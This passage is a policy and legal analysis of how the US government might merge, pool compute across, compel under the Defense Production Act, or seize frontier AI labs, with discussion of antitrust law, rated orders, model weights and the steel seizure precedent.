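The government could instead own the site and equipment and hire the labs to run them, as it does with a contractor at Sandia. Harris and Harris mention a version in which the Energy Department sponsors a consortium of federally funded research and development centres, which universities, nonprofits or companies run for the government under long-term agreements. This gives officials clearer authority than the other arrangements, but it suits investors badly because such centres exist to meet the government's research needs, not to sell products.

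A shared compute pool would combine the labs' chips but leave the companies and their models separate. Labs and cloud companies would promise capacity to a common project, which would assign it to approved training runs. Rivals can already rent compute to each other on a large scale through ordinary contracts. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents, and part of Colossus 2, for up to $15 billion a year. The government could encourage such deals or try to compel them under the Defense Production Act.

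Any of these arrangements would also have to include companies that do not lead in AI models. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute. A company formed from the two would therefore own few of the chips it used. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. Aschenbrenner's joint venture includes the cloud companies as partners, which would give the project a direct claim on their hardware.

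### Technical obstacles

The labs use different mixes of chips. OpenAI has relied mainly on Nvidia's, Google DeepMind uses Google's own TPUs, and Anthropic uses both, along with Amazon's Trainium chips. Engineers must rewrite and retune important parts of a lab's software before it works well on another type of chip. Spreading one training run over several types is also hard, because the chips constantly exchange results and the fast ones have to wait for the slow ones. The mix is becoming more varied. Shipments of TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to 2 million H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*.

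A project could still give each type of chip a different job, such as training on one, running experiments on another and serving users on a third. A single lab can manage several types, as Anthropic does. In the *AI 2027* story, China's merged project struggles with mixed chips and unreliable training code, but solves most of these problems within about a month with help from a stolen AI model. That may be optimistic, but AI now does this kind of software work well.

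Combining the models is harder. Two labs' models differ in size, design and how they split text into pieces, so their weights don't correspond and averaging them would not produce a better model. A merged project would have to choose one lab's model as its base or train a new one, and could use the remaining models to produce training data and check the results. Researchers from the other labs would then have to learn an unfamiliar system, and some of their methods would not carry over, as in jhallard's example of techniques for dense and sparse models.

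Google carried out a smaller merger of this kind in April 2023, when it combined its two main AI research groups, Google Brain and DeepMind. It released the first Gemini model that December. The two groups already shared an owner and a supply of chips. Competing labs would probably take longer to merge, unless AI agents did most of the work of moving code between systems.

Distance is another difficulty. Intelligence specialists told Harris and Harris that links between data centres in different states would be too vulnerable to attack, even on dedicated cables. A project that followed this advice would have to wait for a new site instead of connecting the labs' existing ones.

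### What 2.5 times the compute would buy

In AI 2027, the merger raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 percent to 50 percent. China's project has about 10 percent, so OpenBrain goes from having twice its compute to having five times as much. The United States as a whole has about 70 percent. AI 2027 leaves the other 20 points out of the merger because those chips sit in small clusters, do critical work or would be too hard to bring up to the project's security standards.

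The starting figure is reasonable. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 percent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI was quadrupling its compute each year while the world's total tripled. If both rates held for two more years, its share would reach 18 to 27 percent.

The scenario's final figure, 50 percent of the world's compute, is harder to reach. At the end of 2025, the five labs with the most compute (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the labs inside Google and Meta) together probably used less than that. The government would also have needed chips that Google and Meta used for other purposes, such as recommending content or serving cloud customers. The five labs' combined share has probably risen since then, which would make the figure easier to reach.

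Whether 2.5 times the compute would make research 2.5 times as fast depends on what limits the research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists human labor, data, and compute for experiments, for training and for running AI researchers as separate possible bottlenecks. If a lab already has enough chips but too few good ideas to test, more chips will help little.

Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which describes how easily one input can replace another. Suppose that compute and researchers matter equally to a lab's progress, and that the lab gets 2.5 times the compute with the same staff. If σ is 1, its research speeds up by a factor of the square root of 2.5, or about 1.6. If σ is 0.5, the inputs replace each other less easily and research speeds up by a factor of about 1.4. If σ is zero, research needs the two in fixed proportions,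 so a lab whose researchers had been waiting for chips could speed up by the full factor of 2.5, while a lab that was short of researchers would gain nothing.

Nobody knows which case applies to AI. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) made a first estimate from limited data on AI companies, and its two models gave opposite results. Compute and researchers were good substitutes in the simpler model, but σ was close to zero in the other, which accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments. The second result points to another limit on the gains from a merger. If the merged project used its chips to train models with 2.5 times as much compute, each full-scale experiment would also need 2.5 times as much, and the project could run no more of them than before.

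Not all the new compute would go to research. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and serving users in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*. If OpenBrain took over its rivals' customers, many of the extra chips would be used to serve them. In AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, the leading lab uses about 35 percent of its compute for experiments, 20 percent for producing artificial training data and 5 to 10 percent for running its AI researchers. Most of the rest goes to training and serving customers.

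The gain from the merger in AI 2027 is modest. Three months later, OpenBrain's AI makes research 200 times as fast as it would be with humans alone, and the Chinese project's AI makes it 150 times as fast. OpenBrain has five times the Chinese project's compute, but its research is only a third faster. These numbers are the writers' guesses, and they don't isolate the effect of compute because OpenBrain had also given up some speed to make its model easier to monitor.

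Pooling should help more as AI takes over research. A lab with hundreds of thousands of AI researchers has plenty of labor but too few chips for their experiments, so extra compute would come closer to giving its full value. In the story, OpenBrain's AI researchers are already short of compute. Even then, the country would gain less than OpenBrain, because the chips come from five American projects that stop their own research.

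### Antitrust protection and the dispute of 2026

US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and mergers that may substantially lessen competition. A merger of the leading labs would be an obvious target for a lawsuit. Federal officials could promise not to challenge it, but customers, competitors and state governments can also sue. Antitrust law has not been suspended for AI labs, as it was for the railroads in the First World War.

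Section 708 of the Defense Production Act, on voluntary agreements, offers narrower protection. The president must first find that conditions may threaten the national defense or preparations for it. Officials can then bring companies together to write an agreement, but the government must supervise their meetings and records must be kept. The attorney general, after consulting the head of the Federal Trade Commission, must find that no arrangement less harmful to competition would achieve the same purpose. Companies that keep to the agreement can use it as a defense in antitrust cases, including private ones. Officials have used such agreements to secure commercial ships for the military and to coordinate supplies of medical equipment during the pandemic in 2020.

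Labs could use a voluntary agreement to exchange safety findings, set common security standards or schedule the use of a compute pool. Such agreements are poorly suited to a permanent merger because they expire unless officials renew them and protect only the conduct they cover. They also require the labs' consent, so a lab that preferred to stay outside would remain a competitor unless the government compelled it to join.

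In 2026 the labs were debating cooperation much more limited than a merger. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Sam Altman of OpenAI said that safety work need not wait for one. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the successor to xAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development (Associated Press, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*).

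The subscribers have a difficult case if public statements are their main evidence. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that similar behavior by competitors is not enough on its own, and that plaintiffs must describe facts suggesting an actual agreement. But even a failed suit can be expensive and distracting, which gives some support to Amodei's request. A promise from regulators would not be enough for him, since customers brought this suit.

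The US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, reported in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that most of the antitrust experts who answered its question opposed a formal exemption and preferred guidance from regulators. Guidance might be enough for talks about safety, where the labs mainly need to know which subjects to avoid. Labs that pooled their chips and research would need protection that holds up in court, and a full merger would probably require a new law.

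## What can the Defense Production Act force an AI lab to do?

If the labs refused to cooperate, a president would probably turn first to the Defense Production Act (DPA). It gives the government a strong case for demanding information from a lab or requiring it to fill government orders first. The government would have a weak case for making a lab retrain a model or hand over its weights, although no court has ruled on either. The law is least certain on whether the government could demand service without the lab's usage limits or transfer compute from one lab to another.

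### The text of the act

Congress passed the act in September 1950, early in the Korean War. In *A DPA for the 21st Century* (2021), James Baker, a law professor and former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces, counts 53 reauthorizations since then. He notes that the drafters had steel and tanks in mind, but that later amendments extended the act to critical infrastructure and critical technologies. He has no doubt that it applies to AI. Of the seven original parts, or titles, only I, III and VII remain. The title that let the president requisition property is gone.

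Title I contains the main powers of compulsion. Section 101, codified as *Priority in contracts and orders*, lets the president require any company he finds capable to accept a defense contract and perform it before its other work. Officials use this priorities power by issuing rated orders. The president may also "allocate materials, services, and facilities" in whatever manner, and on whatever conditions, he considers necessary or appropriate for the national defense. Congress added "services" to the allocation power in 1991, which helps the government's case for applying it to AI.

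Section 101's priorities power does not cover employment contracts, so officials cannot use it to make a researcher join or stay at a lab. The president also may not control the general distribution of a material in the civilian market unless he finds that it is scarce and essential to defense, and that defense needs cannot be met any other way without real hardship for civilian buyers.

The government uses the priorities power routinely. The Pentagon alone uses it for about 300,000 orders a year, according to Baker. Most carry the lower of two ratings, DO. The higher rating, DX, needs the approval of the secretary or deputy secretary of defense, and DX orders take precedence over DO orders.

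Under Title III, the government can lend to companies, guarantee their loans, subsidize them, and buy or promise to buy what they make. It cannot use Title III to force a lab to do anything, but it could attach conditions to the money. Recent grants have been small by AI standards. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes $42 million for a gas pipeline and up to $50 million for power lines, both announced in October 2026.

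Section 705, in Title VII, lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" to administer or enforce the act. The Commerce Department normally uses it to survey defense suppliers. In November 2026, for instance, Newsroom America's news on the act included a Commerce and Pentagon survey of about 500 manufacturers.

Anyone who willfully disobeys a Title I order, or withholds information that section 705 requires, commits a crime punishable by a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine is trivial for a frontier lab, but its executives could go to prison. Federal district courts can also order a company to comply.

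A company that obeys gets some legal protection. If it delays a customer's work to fill a government order, the customer cannot collect damages, even if a court later finds the order invalid. Baker doubts that this protection covers injuries to other people. That doubt would worry a lab required to supply a model for a use it considered unsafe.

### When a company may refuse

The Commerce Department's regulation on rated orders, 15 C.F.R. 700.13, generally requires suppliers to accept them. According to FEMA's *Mandatory Acceptance and Rejection Orders*, a supplier must fill a rated order regardless of its other orders. It may not charge more or impose different terms than it would for a comparable ordinary order. It normally has 15 working days to answer a DO order and 10 to answer a DX order, but after a disaster the government can demand an answer within six hours.

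CustomsMobile, which reproduces the full regulation, lists five grounds on which a supplier may refuse:

- The buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale or payment.
- The order is for an item the supplier does not sell or a service it does not perform.
- The supplier makes the item only for its own use and has filled no orders for it in the past two years.
- The buyer makes the item itself (this does not apply when the buyer is the US government).
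- Filling the order would violate another order under the act or related laws.

A lab could use any of the first three. But all five apply "unless otherwise directed by Commerce", so the department could take them away from a lab it wanted to compel. The lab would then have to persuade a court that the act itself does not authorize the order.

### Six demands, from weakest to strongest

| Demand | Government's main argument | Lab's main argument | Stronger case |
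|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reports | Section 705 covers any information needed to administer the act | Continuous peacetime reporting goes beyond the usual surveys | Government |
| First place in the queue | This is the ordinary use of Title I | Very little | Government |
| Service without usage limits | The model is the same and only the terms change | The lab sells no such service | Government, narrowly |
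| Compute for another lab | The allocation power covers materials, services and facilities | Taking a lab's own machines is seizure by another name | Government for new supply, lab for its own machines |
| Retraining a model | "Services" include developing critical technology | This is a new product, and training is a form of expression | Lab |
| Surrender of weights | Weights already exist, so no new product is involved | The lab does not sell them | Lab |

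### Safety reports

Only President Biden has used the act on AI labs, through his 2023 executive order. It required companies building especially large, widely applicable models to disclose safety-test results and details of their training and cybersecurity, according to Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023). They also had to report who owned and held the models' weights.

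The order did not name the section of the act it relied on. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, the Institute for Law & AI's 2024 survey of the powers a president already had over AI, concluded that it was mainly section 705. The Commerce Department announced that it had begun to require reports by late January 2024. It proposed a formal rule that September, but President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, before the rule was final.

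Critics argued that the act exists to increase production, not to restrict it, and that AI was not a national emergency. Bullock and his co-authors found both arguments legally dubious. Section 705 is about obtaining information, and Congress did not limit it to emergencies. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, raised a better objection about the purpose of the reports. It pointed out that Biden's order was partly a response to worries about algorithmic discrimination and job losses, which have little to do with defense. A president who asked only about cyberattacks, weapons and model theft would avoid most of that criticism.

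Biden's use of section 705 was unusual because he wanted ongoing reports, while earlier Commerce Department surveys had described an industry at one moment. The department had last published a survey on AI in 1994. When President George H.W. Bush signed a renewal of the act in 1992, he warned that even peacetime surveys could intrude inappropriately on American businesses. A lab's lawyers could quote his warning, though it does not bind a court.

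No court tested the reporting rule. Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, writes in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (2026) that the rule's main legal legacy is that a lab would now find it harder to argue that the act does not cover AI at all. He adds that this does not make every demand under the act lawful.

Reports would show the government how large a lab's lead is but would not transfer any of it. Baker suggested in 2021 that officials could use section 705 to follow AI research and predict breakthroughs. They could not use it to stop a lab from releasing a model. Lawfare includes the DPA on a shortlist of laws a president might cite to require vetting before release, but section 705's power to demand information is a weak basis for blocking one.

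### First place in the queue

A rated order for access to a model would put a government agency ahead of the lab's other customers for the same product. Rozenshtein calls this authority well established and notes that the government already uses it for software and computer services.

The effect of a rated order depends on how much spare capacity the lab has. Suppose a lab can serve 100 units of demand and its commercial customers are using 90. If the government places a rated order for 20, the lab must serve all 20 and cut its other customers to 80. If those customers were using only 70, the lab could fill the order without cutting anyone's service. The government would pay the normal price in both cases.

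The rating also extends to a lab's suppliers. A lab that needs to rent more compute to fill a rated order must place a rated order with its cloud company, which must then put that work ahead of unrated orders, including any from rival labs. A government contract with one lab can therefore move that lab ahead of the others for compute, which makes the priorities power more useful to a national project.

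The regulation bars anyone from using a rated order to get more than the job requires, or to get it earlier than necessary. Using one to buy production equipment, which would probably include chips for a new data centre, requires specific permission from Commerce or another authorized agency. A lab could not use a small Pentagon contract to get priority on supplies for a giant training cluster unless officials approved.

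### Service without usage limits

Priority access gives the government the lab's product on the lab's usual terms, which can forbid uses the government wants. In February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the act to get Anthropic's model Claude without the company's bans on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The outcome of the legal dispute over such a demand depends on whether the government is asking for an existing product or a new one.

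The government would argue that the product already exists, because the weights and capabilities would stay the same and only the contract would change. It could make this argument under the priorities power, but the regulation lets a supplier insist on its regular terms of sale, so Commerce would first have to override that protection. The allocation power would be easier to use because it expressly lets the president set conditions.

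Rozenshtein thinks Anthropic would probably argue that the restrictions are part of the service. No customer can buy Claude without them, so the government would be ordering something the company does not sell. This argument is stronger if the lab applies the same rules to everyone. The regulation forbids worse terms for rated orders than for comparable ordinary ones, so a lab that had relaxed its restrictions for one customer would have trouble explaining why it could not do the same for the Pentagon.

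If a court agreed that this was a new product, it would have to decide whether the act covers new products. Baker shows that the text supports either reading. Section 101 refers to "performance under contracts", which suggests contracts that already exist, but it also lets the president "require acceptance" of contracts, which suggests new ones. Federal agencies such as FEMA have taken the broader view that the government can make a company accept orders even for things it does not normally make. Baker thinks that if Congress had meant this, the law should state it clearly.

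It remained unclear after the pandemic whether the Act can force a company to make products it does not normally make. General Motors and Ford, which do not normally make ventilators, produced them in partnership with companies that do. Baker says the government worked out such problems case by case.

Rozenshtein quotes Bullock as saying that neither side's argument about the usage limits is "a slam dunk", but thinks the breadth of the allocation power favors the government. That seems right if the limits are only a contract term, which the lab could quickly delete. His view is less clearly right when the lab enforces its limits with separate software that monitors and blocks requests, because removing that software would change the service itself.

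### Compute for another lab

Allocation seems like the natural power for moving compute, because chips count as materials, rented computing as a service and data centres as facilities. During the Korean War, the government used this power to divide aluminum, copper and other scarce metals between military and civilian producers. An order requiring a chipmaker to send part of next year's output to one lab instead of another would look much like those wartime allocations.

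Bullock and his co-authors describe two ways the government could use Title I of the Act. It could reserve scarce chips for companies that meet its licensing requirements, or it could order companies that do not meet them to put other work ahead of developing dangerous models. They say this would be more aggressive than any previous use of Title I, and they consider it unlikely.

One reason for their doubt is that presidents have hardly used the allocation power for decades. Baker found no apparent use since the Korean War, apart from standby plans for civilian aircraft, but Rozenshtein writes that both the Trump and Biden administrations used Title I's broader powers to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic. The two accounts differ partly over what counts as allocation, since officials got most of what they wanted through rated orders. But FEMA did describe its April 2020 rule, which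 kept scarce masks and gloves in the country, as an allocation. A lab that asked a court to treat the power as abandoned would therefore probably lose.

The government would also face the act's limit on controlling the civilian market, which Congress added in 1953 when it ended most controls on civilian goods. A severe chip shortage would help the president make the findings needed to overcome that limit. Officials might also argue that the limit does not apply, either because it mentions only materials, not services, or because moving one company's chips does not control the general distribution of chips.

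The government has a stronger legal basis under the act for redirecting chips that a supplier has not yet delivered than for taking a lab's own working data centre. Redirecting chips changes which customer the seller serves first, whereas taking the data centre would deprive the lab of property. Congress let the act's separate requisition power lapse, so a court could reasonably infer that Congress did not mean the allocation power to be used for requisition. The government would also face a claim for compensation under the Fifth Amendment.

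The compute transfer in *AI 2027* avoids this problem only because the rival labs' executives agree not to sue. Baker thought the allocation power might suit an emergency such as another country's sudden breakthrough in AI. He advised the government to ask the Justice Department before such an emergency what the power allows, and he advised Congress to clarify it.

### Retraining a model

Changing the contract would not remove a model's trained refusals, so the government might order the lab to retrain the model. The retrained model would look much more like a new product, and Rozenshtein considers an order to retrain the harder case for the government.

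The government could argue that retraining a model is a service under the act, which defines "services" to include the development of a critical technology item. The regulation lets a company refuse a service it does not perform, but a lab that already builds special versions of its models for classified work might struggle to claim that it never does custom training.

A lab would invoke the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before they let the executive branch exercise a power of vast economic or political importance. Shortly before Rozenshtein wrote, the Supreme Court had used the doctrine against the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. It is harder to apply to the DPA than to many other laws, because Congress plainly meant to let presidents give orders to industry. But the act doesn't mention forcing a company to redesign its product,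 and Rozenshtein expects the government's position to weaken as its demands move further from priority access.

The closest precedent is the FBI's attempt in 2015 and 2016 to get court orders making Apple help unlock iPhones, in one case by writing new software. A magistrate judge in New York refused, writing that the government wanted "authority that Congress chose not to confer". A judge in California had ordered Apple to help unlock a different phone, but the FBI got into it another way and dropped its request, so no appeals court ruled on the issue.

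The comparison gives a lab only limited help. The FBI relied on the All Writs Act, a short 18th-century law that lets courts issue orders to support their other powers. The DPA expressly empowers the government to compel companies, so the government would start from a better position. But the judges' discomfort with making a company build something that defeats a central feature of its product would still be relevant.

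An order to retrain a model also raises a First Amendment question that a rated order for steel does not. If a lab's choices about how its model responds are editorial decisions, like a newspaper's choice of articles, an order to change them might force the lab to express values it rejects. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some decisions by social media companies about what to show users are protected expression. Several justices doubted how far that protection extends to decisions made by algorithms.

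The government could reply that a model running on a military network is a tool, not a publication, and that nobody reading its output there would take it for the lab's opinion. This seems a good answer for software that sorts satellite images, but a weaker one for a general model that its maker has trained to explain its refusals. Rozenshtein describes the question as unsettled.

Even if the government won in court, it would depend on the lab's staff to do the work, and officials would struggle to tell whether the staff had done it well.

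### Surrender of weights

The government would not need the lab's staff to retrain a model if it had the weights and enough expertise of its own. It could argue that demanding the weights avoids the new-product problem because they already exist. The act's definition of "materials" also helps the government's case, because it includes products and the technical information that goes with their use. On this reading, the president could allocate a copy of the weights to the Pentagon just as he could allocate copper.

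A lab would reply that it sells the use of its model, not the model itself. The regulation lets a supplier refuse to sell something it makes only for its own use if it has filled no orders for the item in the previous two years. If it has sold some, it must accept rated orders up to the amount it sold. That cap would protect a maker of specialized machine tools but do little for a lab, since the government needs only one copy of the weights. Labs that let cloud companies or classified networks run their models would therefore want contracts stating clearly that they supply a service and keep ownership of the weights.

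Officials might instead call the weights information and demand them under section 705. Biden's order required reports on who held the weights and how they were protecting them, but it did not require a copy. A government could defend a request to inspect a model for dangerous abilities, but once it began to use the model for its own work, it would no longer be gathering information to administer the act.

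Price would be another obstacle. Baker reads the act as not requiring companies to accept less than fair market value. Closed weights have no market price, and a copy of a lab's best model might be worth a large part of the company. An order to hand it over would be close to a seizure, and it would be strange for Congress to have put such a power in a rule about which customers are served first.

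### How a lab could fight an order

Courthouse News quotes Bullock as expecting a lawsuit if neither side gave way in such a dispute. Disobedience is a crime, so Rozenshtein thinks a lab would most likely comply under protest and ask a court for a temporary restraining order, which can come within days. A court can restore a lab's usage limits or its place in the queue for chips, but it cannot make officials forget what they learned from a copy of the weights, so a lab would have to get the restraining order before handing over the weights.

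Baker predicted six kinds of challenge to using the act on AI. Companies might argue that an order has nothing to do with national defense, goes beyond the act or its regulations, or relies on a power that has lapsed through disuse. They might also invoke the First Amendment's protection of speech, the Fourth's protection against unreasonable searches, or the Fifth's requirements of due process and compensation for taken property. Judges would have few modern rulings to guide them, because most of the important cases date from the 1950s.

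This uncertainty can help the government even if it never issues an order. Baker observed that having a power available is sometimes enough to get results through consultation, and Rozenshtein made the same point about Hegseth's threat to Anthropic. A lab that depends on federal contracts might give in to a demand it could have defeated in court. Anthropic held out, and Lawfare reported that within days the administration had apparently dropped the DPA threat and chosen a different measure.

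Threats to use the act can also erode the political support it needs, because Congress has to keep renewing it. Democratic Senators Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim warned that using the act as a weapon against American companies would destroy its bipartisan support, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026).

### Is the act still in force?

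The act was in force in early December 2026, but only until December 11. Its main powers had been due to expire on September 30, but a stopgap spending bill extended the act for as long as the stopgap lasts (Senate Appropriations Committee summary, *Continuing Appropriations Act, 2027*). Congress passed the bill (Trapnell 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*), and a cybersecurity law that it also extended was still in effect in November (DiMolfetta 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*).

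Congress had not agreed on a further extension by December 6, when KFBK News Radio published *Congress Faces Gov't Shutdown Deadline On Dec 11th* (2026). The article reports that the White House had suggested another stopgap until March 31, while some Democrats preferred one ending in February. Either bill would need a separate provision to renew the DPA, because continuing agencies' funding would not extend the act.

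If the act lapsed, the government would lose its general power to issue rated orders and allocate compute, along with section 705. The provisions on voluntary agreements, foreign investment and protection from liability would survive because they have no expiry date. Under a 1975 law, the president would also keep the power to allocate supplies to increase domestic energy production. Baker thought a future government might use that power to make sure data centres had electricity, so a president could retain some influence over AI.

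A longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), is pending in the House and would extend the expiring powers to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved it 41 to 0 in April, but no senator had introduced a matching bill by August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026).

The bill would also narrow Title I, which now lets the president use the priorities power whenever he considers it necessary or appropriate for the national defense. Under the bill, he could use it only to address a national emergency or natural disaster that he had declared, or a public health emergency. Hegseth's threat in February was not tied to any of these. The change might not restrain a determined president much, since he can declare a national emergency without asking Congress. But the declaration would have to be public,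 and Congress and the courts could examine it. The changes to Title I that the Congressional Research Service describes would not settle whether the government can order a product that a company does not make.

The bill would loosen some controls on spending. Congress must now generally pass a law before Title III purchases and subsidies for one industrial shortfall can total more than $50 million. The bill would instead require officials to notify Congress once the total passed $100 million. It would also set rules for using the act to buy shares in companies, and would raise the amount that the act's fund can carry over each year from $750 million to $2 billion.

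Some critics want to narrow the act further. The National Taxpayers Union's *Recent Defense Production Act Use on AI & Drug Manufacturing Should Prompt Congressional Reevaluation* urges Congress to consider targeted reforms before it renews such broad powers. In *The Defense Production Act*, a paper for the libertarian Cato Institute, Grabow (2026) objects that presidents of both parties have turned a wartime law into a general tool for managing the economy. Baker wants a clearer act that officials would be more willing to use in a crisis. Rozenshtein would rather have Congress write rules for military AI directly, because he thinks a law about factory production is the wrong place to decide which uses of a model a lab may refuse.

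## Could the US government seize or buy a lab outright?

A president acting alone probably could not seize a lab and keep it. Congress could authorize a seizure, but the Constitution would require the government to pay the owners, and OpenAI and Anthropic together might cost around $2 trillion. Officials and politicians have so far shown more interest in owning part of a lab than in owning a whole one.

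### The steel seizure case

The steelworkers' union called a nationwide strike for 12:01 a.m. on April 9, 1952, during the Korean War. President Truman believed a stoppage would endanger the war effort, so a few hours before the deadline he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take possession of most of the country's steel mills. The mills' operations changed little. The companies' presidents became operating managers for the government, and the companies could still pay dividends.

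The companies obeyed under protest and sued. On June 2, 55 days after the seizure, they won 6 to 3 in the U.S. Supreme Court in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). Justice Hugo Black wrote for the Court that a president's power to seize property must come from an act of Congress or from the Constitution. No statute authorized this seizure, and in 1947 Congress had rejected an amendment that would have allowed seizures in labor emergencies. The president's command of the armed forces also did not let him take private property to keep factories running. Two statutes did let him take property under certain conditions, but the government admitted that it had not met those conditions. It called the procedure in one of the statutes, the DPA, "much too cumbersome".

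The government also argued that a court did not need to stop the seizure because the owners could claim compensation later. The Court doubted that they could recover money for an unlawful seizure, and added that the damage to a running business would be hard to measure. A lab could argue more forcefully than a steel company that later compensation would be inadequate, because officials could copy its weights long before a judge valued them.

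Lawyers now cite the case mostly for a separate opinion by Justice Robert Jackson, who sorted presidential actions into three categories. A president's power is greatest when Congress has authorized what he does. When Congress has neither granted nor denied the power, he acts in a "zone of twilight", where the result depends more on events than on legal theory. His power is weakest when he acts against the expressed or implied will of Congress. Jackson put the steel seizure in this last category because Congress had passed three laws on taking or seizing property and Truman had used none of them.

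### With, without or against Congress

A president who seized a lab under a law written for that purpose would have the strongest legal position. Courts would presume the seizure was valid, and the owners could mostly dispute only how much compensation the government owed them.

If Congress had passed no such law, a president who seized an AI lab and ignored the existing laws on seizing factories would probably end up in Jackson's weakest category, where Truman was. The president would want to claim the zone of twilight instead, on the grounds that Congress has said nothing about seizing AI labs. Jackson's reasoning makes that difficult, because he considered whether Congress had left the seizure of private property in general an open field, not just whether it had addressed steel strikes, and he found that it had not.

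The president's legal power to seize a lab would certainly be at its weakest if Congress had voted down a bill to authorize the seizure. Several senators have proposed bills that would direct federal agencies to explore "potential nationalization" of AI, but an order to study nationalization would not authorize anyone to carry it out.

An extreme emergency might change the result. The three dissenters in 1952 would have upheld Truman's order. Justice Tom Clark voted against Truman, but only because Congress had prescribed other procedures. Where Congress had not done so, he thought a president's power depended on how grave the crisis was. Justice Harold Burton, who also voted against Truman, noted that the country did not face an imminent invasion or attack. A president with good evidence that someone was about to use a lab's model in a devastating attack might therefore win over judges whom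 Truman could not. General alarm about China's progress would be much less persuasive, especially to judges who shared Jackson's suspicion that emergency powers "would tend to kindle emergencies".

### The seizure powers that remain

The DPA's original Title II let the president requisition equipment, supplies and materials urgently needed for national defense. To take land or buildings, he had to force a sale through the ordinary courts. Title II ended on June 30, 1953, as the Korean War was ending, according to *Statement of Luke A. Nicastro* (Nicastro, 2024), testimony to a House subcommittee. Congress formally repealed it in 2009, according to the U.S. Code.

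Two other seizure laws survive. The one that needs no war comes from the 1948 draft law and appears in the U.S. Code's *Utilization of industry*. It works in steps:

1. The president places an order with a company for articles or materials whose purchase Congress has authorized exclusively for the armed forces or the nuclear weapons programme.
2. If the order is worth more than $25 million, he must notify the armed services committees and wait 60 days of continuous session, during which either house may disapprove.
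3. The company must fill the order on time and give it whatever priority the president sets.
4. If the company "refuses or fails" to do so, the president may take immediate possession of its plant or other facility and run it to produce what the government needs.

The government then pays a fair rent. A company officer who willfully disobeys an order can go to prison for up to three years. President George H.W. Bush delegated the power to place these orders in January 1991, days before the Gulf War began, so officials still considered the law usable.

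This law is poorly suited to seizing an AI lab. It covers "articles or materials" and doesn't mention services, which are what labs mostly sell. Officials would have to persuade a court that a trained model is an article and that a data centre is a facility for producing it. Even then, they could run the facility only for the government's needs, and a lab could avoid seizure by filling the order. But the law applies to companies that fail to fill an order as well as those that refuse, so a lab that tried to retrain a model for the Pentagon and missed the deadline could lose possession of its site. The government could also avoid the 60-day wait by pricing a single custom model below $25 million.

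The other law, found under *Industrial mobilization* in the U.S. Code, applies only "in time of war or when war is imminent". The president can then order from a company any necessary product that it makes or can make. If the company refuses, he can seize a plant that makes, or could readily be converted to make, arms or necessary supplies for the armed forces. The law has no dollar threshold or waiting period. A confrontation over Taiwan might meet its condition, although the law does not define when war is imminent.

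Declaring a national emergency would add little to the government's power to take over a lab. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law presidents most often use in declared emergencies, lets them freeze foreign-owned property, but confiscate it only after an attack on the United States or during armed hostilities. The law could reach a foreign investor's shares in a lab, but not those of its American owners.

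The government can already use any patented invention or copyrighted work under a successor to the 1918 law that ended the Navy's radio patent disputes, and the owner can sue only for payment. But the law doesn't require owners to hand anything over. Labs protect weights and training methods mainly by keeping them secret, so the government would still need another way to obtain them.

### What a new law would need

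Black wrote that Congress's power to take private property for public use was "beyond question". The difficulty would be writing a law that covered what makes a lab valuable. A law that took only a lab's buildings and equipment would miss the weights if they were stored on a cloud company's servers. Congress would need to list the weights, code, data and contracts for rented compute in the law, and specify which the government would own and which it would only use temporarily.

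Congress would also need to provide money. Justice William Douglas argued in the steel case that a seizure is a taking, and that only the branch able to pay for it can authorize it. A president who took a lab without funds from Congress would create a debt he had no power to pay.

The 1918 railroad act is a useful template because it set a formula for payment, named a court for disputes and limited how long federal control could last. The Regional Rail Reorganization Act of 1973 is a closer example for a permanent transfer. Under it, Congress moved the lines of bankrupt northeastern railroads to a new corporation, Conrail, and the old owners received Conrail securities. The Supreme Court let the plan go ahead in 1974 because the owners could sue the government if those securities were worth less than what they had lost.

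No law could transfer the staff, because the Thirteenth Amendment forbids forced labor.

### What counts as the property

Courts normally base Fifth Amendment compensation on what the owner lost, usually the market price, not on what the government gained. So if a model gave the United States a decisive military advantage, its owners would have no claim to the value of that advantage.

Taking all of a company's shares is legally the simplest approach, because investors already price them. The government would also take on the company's obligations. According to jhallard, labs have signed contracts to buy tens of billions of dollars' worth of compute, assuming they could keep raising money.

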